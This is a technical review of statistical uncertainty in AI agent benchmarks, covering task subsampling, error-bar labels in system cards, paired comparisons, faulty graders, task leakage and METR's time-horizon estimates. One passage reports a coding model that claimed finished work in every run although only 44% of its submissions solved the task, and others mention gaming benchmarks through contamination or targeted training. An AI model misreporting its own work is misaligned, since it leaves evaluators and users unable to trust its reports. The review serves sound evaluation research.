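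The share of tasks needed to compare two agents varies greatly between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which agent was better. The partial evaluation had to be wrong at most 5% of the time, leave at most 25% of comparisons undecided and cover all the task groups. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, even 95% was not enough. However, the full benchmark's result could depend on a single task, so some of the tasks were needed just to reproduce noise.

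Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for 12% of the cost. However, it never covered all the domains properly and failed to detect four of the five leads larger than 5 points.

Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can preserve the ranking of agents but distort their scores. Tasks that about half of earlier agents solved separate agents well, but selecting only these leaves out the easy and the impossible tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that such a selection ranked agents almost correctly, but their scores differed from those on the full benchmark by 22.8 points on average.

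*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing 20% of a benchmark's tasks to estimate the full score. The table gives the median error in percentage points for four of them. Category partition cycles through groups of tasks with similar descriptions and labels. The last method in the table picks the tasks that a language model judges hardest.

| Benchmark | Random | Category partition | Medium difficulty | Judged hardest |
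|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 11.1 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 25.3 |
| τ-bench airline | 10.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks and was significantly better than random selection overall. But it always picks the same tasks on a given benchmark, so a lucky selection lowers the error for every agent tested there, and an unlucky one can raise it a lot, as happened on USACO. The significance test treated each combination of agent and benchmark as separate evidence, although there were only ten selections.

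Random selection also lets the evaluator calculate the likely error in advance. With 100 tasks selected from 500 and a success rate of 73%, the expected error is about 3.2 points, close to the 3.3 in the table. Neither random selection nor category partition requires results from earlier agents, so neither depends on a new agent resembling them.

### Estimating a full score from a few tasks

HSPR, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses earlier agents' results to predict how a new agent would do on tasks it hasn't attempted. It first estimates each task's difficulty and groups together tasks solved by exactly the same earlier agents. The new agent then attempts one task at a time. After each result, HSPR updates its estimates of the agent's ability and of its success rate in each group, then picks the task that should most reduce the uncertainty about the agent's full score. When the budget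 runs out, HSPR simulates the remaining tasks many times and bases its estimate on the median score.

The table gives the average error in points when the new agent attempts 10% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks attempted | Random selection | HSPR | HSPR, worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 30 of 300 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 of 500 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench (full) | 229 of 2,294 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
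| SWE-bench Pro | 73 of 730 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Much of the gain comes from choosing tasks one at a time. With the same statistical model but randomly chosen tasks, the average error over the four benchmarks rose from 1.7 to 3.1 points.

These errors are small enough for a rough check of one agent, but a comparison of two agents is affected by the errors in both estimates. HSPR also assumes that the new agent's successes and failures follow patterns seen in earlier agents. Chen and colleagues tested it on agents held out from the same published collections, and some of these agents may share a model or scaffold with the agents used for fitting. They did not test large changes in model or scaffold.

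A much stronger new agent's score would be harder to estimate. On the full SWE-bench, about 41% of the tasks had not been solved by any earlier agent, and the test agents solved fewer than 2% of those. HSPR can partly adjust to an agent that breaks this pattern by solving many of them, because it used 13% of its attempts on such tasks, but its accuracy in that case is unknown. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the score on the full benchmark, so for a claim about new tasks it would be no more precise than that score.

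## What reviews of published evaluation reports have found

Few published evaluations report how uncertain their scores are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't fit the review, such as those that introduced no benchmark, which left 522. A group of 29 experts excluded another 77 and answered a set of questions about each remaining paper, including which statistical methods it used.

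The 16.0% is approximate. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening kept 89% of those that people would have included, so the review probably missed some benchmarks. One expert coded each paper, and a second coded a random 46 of them. Their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means giving the same answer 76% of the time. Coding errors could have moved the 16.0% by several points, but most papers are very unlikely to have reported uncertainty. Since the figure includes papers with any kind of uncertainty estimate, the share with a significance test is probably lower.

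Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the papers selected any of their tasks at random. Standard errors for a general claim are calculated on the assumption that tasks were selected this way.

The review leaves out leaderboards and the reports that developers publish with new models, although many people get their information about agents from these.

### What the error bars show

Developers now put error bars on their charts more often, but readers can't always tell what the bars mean. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) collects recent examples. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors, but only in two views of an interactive chart. Scale AI prints a ± without a label, and its full leaderboard calls it a "range". The only 95% intervals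 Arawjo found were METR's. The collection is informal, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

The distinction matters because a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the p-value for their difference is about 0.16 if these bars just touch, and about 0.006 if their 95% intervals just touch. Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals, preferably drawn so that the color fades out beyond the limits.

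Arawjo also criticizes Anthropic for labeling recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The criticism is fair, because the label doesn't give the type of bar or the confidence level, so readers can't tell whether a bar extends one standard error to each side or about two. Unlike many labels, though, it does identify what Anthropic resampled. If "within problems" means that the problems stayed fixed, the bars can support claims only about those problems.

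Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, labels its capability results in several other ways:

| Result | Published label | States the level? | States the source of variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table of all benchmarks | None | No | No |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | ± | No | No |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | ±0.4, n=5 | No | Partly |
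| ChartQAPro and other image tests | 95% CI | Yes | No |
| ProgramBench with several agents | 95% interval, from variance across tasks | Yes | Yes |

A reader can sometimes work out what an unlabeled ± means. Mythos 5 answered 87.0% of DeepSearchQA's 900 prompts fully correctly, ±2.2%. The usual 95% interval for 900 independent prompts extends 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13/900), or 2.2 points, to each side. The other eight ± figures in the same breakdown also match this formula to within 0.1 points, so all nine are almost certainly 95% intervals that treat the prompts as a sample.

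The ± for the Legal Agent Benchmark must mean something else. Mythos 5 completed 16.91% of 1,235 tasks, averaged over five runs. If the tasks are a sample, the standard error is smallest when every task has the same success rate, because all 6,175 runs are then independent. That minimum is √(0.169 × 0.831/6,175), or 0.48 points. The published 0.4 is smaller, so it can only describe variation between runs on the same tasks. A 95% interval for similar legal tasks would have a margin of between 0.9 and 2.1 points on each side. The document therefore uses ± in two senses, and a reader who didn't do the arithmetic would overestimate the precision of the legal score.

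Developers also use different scores for different tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclose about their safety tests. One developer reported pass@12 for cybersecurity challenges and often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks. For multiple-choice questions on biological risks, it reported consensus@32, which scores the most common of 32 answers. A pass@12 from one developer and a pass@1 from another can differ widely even if the agents are equally good. Several other entries are marked "No tests reported".

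### Three comparisons recomputed

Anthropic's system card reports the number of tasks and runs for several agentic benchmarks, but not the per-task results needed for a paired comparison. The overall scores are still sometimes enough to decide whether a difference is real.

**SWE-bench Verified: the difference stands.** Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of the 500 software issues and the older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%, a lead of 6.9 points. Their failure rates, f_A and f_B, are 4.5% and 11.4%. On any one task, the difference between two agents' success rates can't exceed the sum of their failure rates. It also can't exceed 1, so its square is never larger than the difference itself. The average squared difference is therefore at most f_A + f_B, which puts an upper limit on the paired standard error:

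$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}\le\sqrt{\frac{f_A+f_B-(f_A-f_B)^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.159-0.005}{500}}=0.018.$$

The lead is at least 3.9 times this standard error, regardless of how many runs Anthropic made or how the failures overlap. Issues from the same project aren't fully independent, but accounting for this would have to double the standard error to make the lead statistically insignificant. Mythos 5 is better on these issues and probably on similar ones.

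On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. With five runs per task, that is 375 and 368 successes out of 445 runs each. Run noise alone could explain this 1.6-point lead. On the later version 4.0, every agent had mixed results, succeeding on some runs and failing on others, on at least 27% of the tasks. A task with one or four successes in five runs has an estimated run variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.20, and a task with two or three successes has more. If 27% of the tasks in version 2.1 were also mixed, each agent's average run variance would be at least 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.054. The standard error of the difference on these fixed tasks would then be at least √(2 × 0.054/445), or 1.6 points, which is as large as the lead.

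Version 2.1 is easier, so it may have fewer mixed tasks. But Fable 5's lead would be significant only if fewer than about six of the 89 tasks (7%) were mixed. Anthropic also reports that its own test of GPT-5.5 gave 83%, while Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% with the same scaffold and reasoning effort. These two scores for one agent differ by more than the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The result doesn't support even the narrow claim that Fable 5 is better on these 89 tasks, and a claim about similar tasks would need stronger evidence.

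The published OSWorld-Verified scores are not enough to judge whether Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is statistically significant. Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on 361 desktop tasks and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, again a lead of 1.6 points, or about six tasks. Assuming each agent either always or never solves a given task, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.03 if Mythos 5 solved six tasks that Opus 4.8 failed and failed none that Opus 4.8 solved. With the same overall scores, the p-value would be 0.33 if Mythos 5 solved 16 tasks that Opus 4.8 failed and failed ten that Opus 4.8 solved.

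The narrower claim about these 361 tasks is also undecided, because it depends on how stable the results are. The lead would be about three standard errors if 10% of the tasks had mixed results, but less than two if 40% did. Anthropic already has the results for each task, which would settle both questions.

A labeled standard error makes such checks much easier. A note in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of a later model, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0%. This lead is 3.7 times its standard error, even when calculated without pairing and with the larger standard error for each score. Opus 5's lead of 4.3 points over Fable 5, however, would be significant only if the two models' scores were correlated at 0.80 or higher across tasks, above the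 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic has described as typical.

The same note compares Anthropic's score for Fable 5, 24.7%, with the 21.4% on the public leaderboard, and describes the difference as within noise. If the standard error of about 4 points includes variation between tasks, it is too large for this comparison, because both tests used the same benchmark. With three runs per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.7, run noise makes up only an eighth of the variance, so the standard error of the difference is about 2 points instead of 5.7. The gap of 3.3 points is still compatible with noise, but less clearly so.

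### Faulty graders

Like a strict memory limit, a faulty grader can shift the score in every run, and no interval includes that shift.

Automatic tests can reject correct answers. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests score the result. On 34 of the 200 tasks, the original program scored below 0.9 on those tests, so Anthropic dropped them. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the grading code rejected answers in a format that GPT-5.5 tended to use, even when the shape was equivalent. The instructions also mixed up the camera positions of the images. Anthropic fixed both problems and proposed the corrections to the benchmark's maintainers. If a grader penalizes one model's style, more runs don't remove the bias and only make the resulting difference more statistically significant.

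An agent's own account of whether it completed a task can be unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted finished work in every run, but an independent check found that only 44% of its submissions solved the task.

Evaluators often use a language model to judge open-ended work. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, even if the rankings agree.

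Researchers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people, but this percentage can mislead when most runs pass. If two graders both pass the same 85 of 100 runs, both fail another five and disagree on the other ten, they agree 90% of the time. Given how often each passes a run, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, is only 0.44.

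Significance tests on judges' scores can give false positives even when kappa is high. Arawjo simulated such tests and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". With pass-or-fail grades and Cohen's kappa, some risk also remains when agreement is high. This is probably because a judge that agrees closely with people adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one agent can produce a significant result.

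For example, suppose agents A and B each attempt 500 different tasks and both actually succeed on 60%. The judge grades B perfectly but marks a quarter of A's failures as successes, perhaps because A describes its work more confidently. A then scores 70% and B scores 60%. The judge and a human grader would agree on 95% of all runs, with a kappa of 0.89. Yet A's false 10-point lead is 3.3 standard errors, with a p-value below 0.001.

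Arawjo recommends correcting the judge's scores with prediction-powered inference. People grade a random subset of the runs, and the analyst adjusts the judge's scores by the average difference between the human and judge grades. If people graded 100 of each agent's runs, they would find about ten undeserved passes for A and none for B, so A's score would fall back to about 60%. Because the correction is itself an estimate, it raises the standard error of the difference between the agents' scores from 3.0 to about 4.2 points. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades, and Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is below 0.2.

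### Unequal conditions and leaked tasks

Comparisons between companies' models often combine scores from different setups. Anthropic generally takes other developers' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. Differences in setup can change scores substantially. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury documents, the same model, Opus 4.8, scored 66.2% in Anthropic's scaffold, which supplied the documents as text, and 48.1% in a test by the benchmark's developer, Databricks, which supplied them as images, a gap of 18 points.

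It can even be unclear which model produced a score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that hand some requests to Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of its runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason.

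Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) deals with the problem by giving two scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1. With Opus models as a fallback, Fable 5.1 passed 85.02% of 267 runs, which is the result a customer gets. Counting runs that used the fallback as failures lowers the figure to 79.03% and shows what Fable 5.1 did alone. An evaluator has to choose between these scores before calculating any interval.

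Leaked tasks are another source of error. If a model's training data included the answers, its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks. One way to look for leakage is to test the model without tools or reasoning. *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, under these conditions. The summary treats this as a sign of limited leakage, though some of the answers may have been guesses or ordinary knowledge. Agents can also find published answers during a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions, searches the transcripts for copied answers and marks confirmed cases as wrong.

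### The blind replay script

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes an extreme case of a valid but misleading score. Researchers at Meta recorded a leading model's clicks and keystrokes from a successful run on each OSWorld task it had completed. A script of about one megabyte then replayed them without using any information from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, while the model scored 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

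The script works because these benchmarks always start each task from the same state, so a sequence of actions that succeeded once will nearly always succeed again. If the researchers record k runs per task, the script can solve every task that the model solved at least once, so its expected score is the model's pass@k. In the invented example, a script made from Agent B's five runs would score 70% on the ten tasks if they always started from the same state. This would be higher than Agent A's 62%, although B succeeds in only 42% of its own runs.

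The script's half-point lead on OSWorld doesn't show that it is better than the model, because the script would fail if a button moved. A confidence interval for the script's score doesn't account for that weakness. It would be just as narrow as the model's, and just as correct for the OSWorld tasks. On DigiWorld, the Meta team's benchmark of 15 mobile apps, the starting state varies, and the script scored 6.9% against the model's 45.7%.

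The script had access to successful runs on the test tasks, which an ordinary agent should not have, so the experiment doesn't prove that real agents get their OSWorld scores by memorizing solutions. But a developer who trains or tunes an agent on the same tasks may produce an agent that relies partly on memorized solutions, and evaluators couldn't tell from the score alone. They can check by changing the starting state or writing new tasks.

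### Reporting guidance and the cost of following it

In proposed guidelines, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals and to reduce the effect of errors by AI judges. Arawjo, who summarizes the guidelines, supports both requests but criticizes the guidelines for not recommending methods for small evaluations or for judges' scores. An evaluator with 30 tasks could follow the guidelines and still report a bootstrap interval that is much too narrow. NIST's February 2026 report gives more guidance on choosing which quantity to estimate.

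Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark papers. They recommend that researchers report the sample size, justify the statistical power, and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. They also recommend describing any human graders and using measures that reflect disagreement among them.

Repeated runs are expensive, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows, and many evaluators would say they can't afford them. Bean and colleagues accept that confidence intervals may be too expensive in some cases, and ask researchers to discuss the tradeoff instead.

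Even if an evaluator skips extra runs for this reason, one run on each task is enough to calculate a Wilson interval for the success rate on similar tasks. This interval is usually wider than necessary for a claim about only the tasks tested, so it is a cautious choice there too.

Several useful disclosures need no extra runs:

- The result of every run on every task. For the OSWorld comparison, this would be a file with 361 rows and ten columns.
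- The numbers of tasks and runs, and any tasks left out, with the reasons.
- A complete label for the error bars, such as "95% confidence intervals from resampling tasks; 89 tasks, five runs each".
- The scaffold, the time and token limits, and the share of runs in which another model took over.
- The name and version of any AI judge and, if people checked its grades, its error rate for each agent separately.
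- How many scaffolds, prompts or settings the developer tried before choosing the published one.

Some companies keep their tasks private to prevent leaks. They can still publish the result for each task by number, without the task's text, so that readers could run a paired test.

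## A worked case: uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates

METR publishes the data and code behind its best-known results, so outsiders have been able to recalculate them. Its time-horizon chart expresses the ability of language models in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

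Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

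### From runs to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

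METR then uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and makes about six to eight runs per task. The horizon therefore reflects a model's performance in a scaffold that suits it, not its average performance over many scaffolds.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) gives an equation equivalent to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t),$$

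where p is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t. The horizon h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the slope β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed in 65% of runs on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. METR considers a horizon meaningless on benchmarks where most models have a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly.

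The tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For each model separately, it finds the h and β that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],$$

where w_i is the weight of task i and S_i is the share of runs on it that succeeded.

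The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × 2^(−1.39/β), which is about a fifth of the 50% horizon when the slope β is 0.6.

### What the bootstrap covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve, and repeats the whole process many times.

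Resampling task families accounts for variation in the kinds of work included, resampling tasks accounts for variation among tasks of the same kind, and resampling runs accounts for luck within a task. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty and says this choice often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

Luck within a task matters much less. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of model-task pairs, every run ended the same way. If runs were independent and task length alone determined the chance of success, the figure would be about 60%. Resampling at three levels counts some of the noise more than once, as in the Meta study, but this has little effect when tasks differ this much.

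The bootstrap treats the human completion times as exact and the logistic curve as correct. It also draws only from METR's 228 tasks, none of which takes people longer than 30 hours.

### Why strong models have wide intervals

METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them are guesses.

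To locate the 50% point well, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model usually fails. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data. Suppose a model's curve has a slope of 0.41, about what METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6, and the evaluation has a group of 16-hour tasks. If the curve predicts a 50% success rate on those tasks, the horizon is 16 hours. At 60% it is 32 hours, and at 70%, 67 hours. With only a few dozen tasks of 8 hours or more, a different result on three of them could account for most of that difference. The slope is uncertain too, and a shallower one moves the crossing point further beyond the data. This is why the interval extends further upward than downward.

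METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### How much the curve matters

A model's failures on very easy tasks can raise its estimated horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. This moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones. When METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

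An error in METR's software had a similar effect. The program penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR has also published how Opus 4.6's horizons change under other reasonable choices. Some figures below are approximate and come from METR's reported percentage changes.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
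|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 50 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Same slope, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |

METR points out that all the 50% horizons lie within the published interval. But the alternatives are all lower than the standard estimate, so the errors don't simply cancel. The version with the same slope for all models is the best candidate to replace the standard one. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the others, this version was the most accurate of those tested.

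Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the curve from the data by fitting two statistical models to METR's results for 26 language models. The first replaces the straight line in log task length with a spline, a flexible curve that all the language models share. The second is an item-response model that also gives each task its own difficulty, allows for similarity among tasks in the same family, and uses a beta-binomial distribution for repeated runs.

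Both show that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for language models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. An increase in a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, but it fitted a separate spline for each language model, which is a harder estimation problem.

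On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, the new statistical models predicted held-out task families better than the common-slope version. Most of the improvement came from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these language models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest language models, the different curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for the GPT-4 era more than those for 2026.

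### 50% and 80% horizons

The choice of curve affects the 50% and 80% horizons differently. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon under the standard curve and about a fifth under the common slope, a difference that matters to someone who needs a dependable agent.

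The 80% in an 80% horizon is an average success rate over tasks of that length, so the rate on any one task may differ. The model could always solve 80% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case retries wouldn't help.

In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by an order of magnitude and that its data couldn't distinguish between different trajectories of progress. METR's later comparison supports correcting recent 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

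### Errors in the human times

The time one person takes on a task is a noisy measure of the task's length. METR estimates that 80% of individual successful attempts take a time within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging the times of four attempts would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

Even random errors in the human times bias the results. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too high, so METR expects its horizon estimates for the strongest models to be too long. To estimate the bias, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This produced the adjusted figures in the table. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in the 50% horizons of leading models.

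Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR averages human times over successful attempts only, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Adding the uncertainty in human times to the bootstrap widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

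These errors would be much harder to remove for longer tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, even if every attempt succeeded.

### Changes to the task set

In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the current 228, raising the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. According to METR (2026), most of the new estimates for 14 models fell within the old intervals, and the upper limits became tighter.

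The older set had especially few tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only six tasks between 2 and 4 hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on such contests, without improving its general programming ability.

A few tasks still have a large influence in the new version. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, which contributes five of the 228 tasks. On three of those five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization problems, so its RE-Bench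 results may reflect a real strength in the kind of work these five tasks test.

### Is one model better than another?

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the chart for failing to separate models that clearly differ. It gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later. This is a fair criticism of the chart, but the overlap doesn't show that the data can't separate the two models.

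METR draws a separate set of tasks for each model when it calculates the intervals. But all the models attempt largely the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for their length, all the models' horizons will tend to be too long. This shared error belongs in each model's interval but mostly cancels when models are compared.

Suppose two models each have an interval that extends by a factor of two either way. The intervals don't overlap only if one horizon is more than four times the other. But a ratio of 2.7 would be significant at the 5% level if the errors were independent, and a ratio of 1.55 would be enough if their correlation were 0.8. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but anyone can estimate the real value from METR's data by drawing the same tasks for both models in each resample and recording the ratio of their horizons.

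A paired comparison of success rates can show which model is better on tasks like these without estimating a horizon. It uses the same results and avoids errors in the human times and the fitted curve. It also works when both models solve most of the longest tasks and neither horizon is well defined. Strengths specific to one model, such as Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench, don't cancel whether the comparison uses success rates or horizons.

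### Are horizons growing, and how fast?

The long-term growth is far larger than the uncertainty. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the estimated horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Using the lower or upper limit of Opus 4.6's interval instead of 12 hours would give a doubling time of 5.5 or 3.5 months. GPT-4's horizon is also uncertain, because task length predicts difficulty poorly in that range. If it were really 15 minutes, the doubling time would be 6.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the long-term growth.

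An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons changed much more.

Errors that depend on task length can change the estimated trend. Newer models have longer horizons, so overestimating human times for long tasks lengthens their horizons but barely changes those of older models, which makes growth look too fast. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, though the available data can't test this. The human times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and growth would look too slow.

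Shared tasks also make a trend line look more certain than it is. An ordinary regression treats each model's error as independent, so its interval for the doubling time shrinks as more models are added. But a few unusual tasks can shift the estimated horizons of a generation of models in the same direction, and testing more models on those tasks doesn't average out the error. The analyst should instead draw one set of tasks, estimate every model's horizon on it, calculate the doubling time and repeat.

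The same problem explains how a new task set can change the trend while most individual estimates stay within their old intervals. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, contrasts METR's earlier doubling time of 7 months with a new pace of about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Part of the difference arises because the slower figure includes older models.

It is harder to tell whether growth has accelerated than whether it exists. After ten months, doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.5, which is about the ratio of Opus 4.6's estimate to the lower limit of its interval. One new model therefore isn't enough to tell which doubling time is right. Charts that show only record-setting models are also biased, because a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate is too high by chance. These chance errors grow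 as the intervals widen, which probably makes recent growth look somewhat too fast.

METR's newest estimate also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set with harder tasks, some of which are estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set. These tasks reduce the problem of models solving nearly everything. But most of the human completion times for them are estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, so systematic error in the times for the longest tasks is a greater concern. If the estimates doubled the measured horizon at the end of a year but were accurate at the beginning, a true doubling time of 5.1 months would look like 3.6. Growth would still be very fast, but forecasts that extend the trend for several years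 would change greatly.

Faisal reports that the new set also includes a few tasks that require judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use, and that no model's design was good enough. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at such work.

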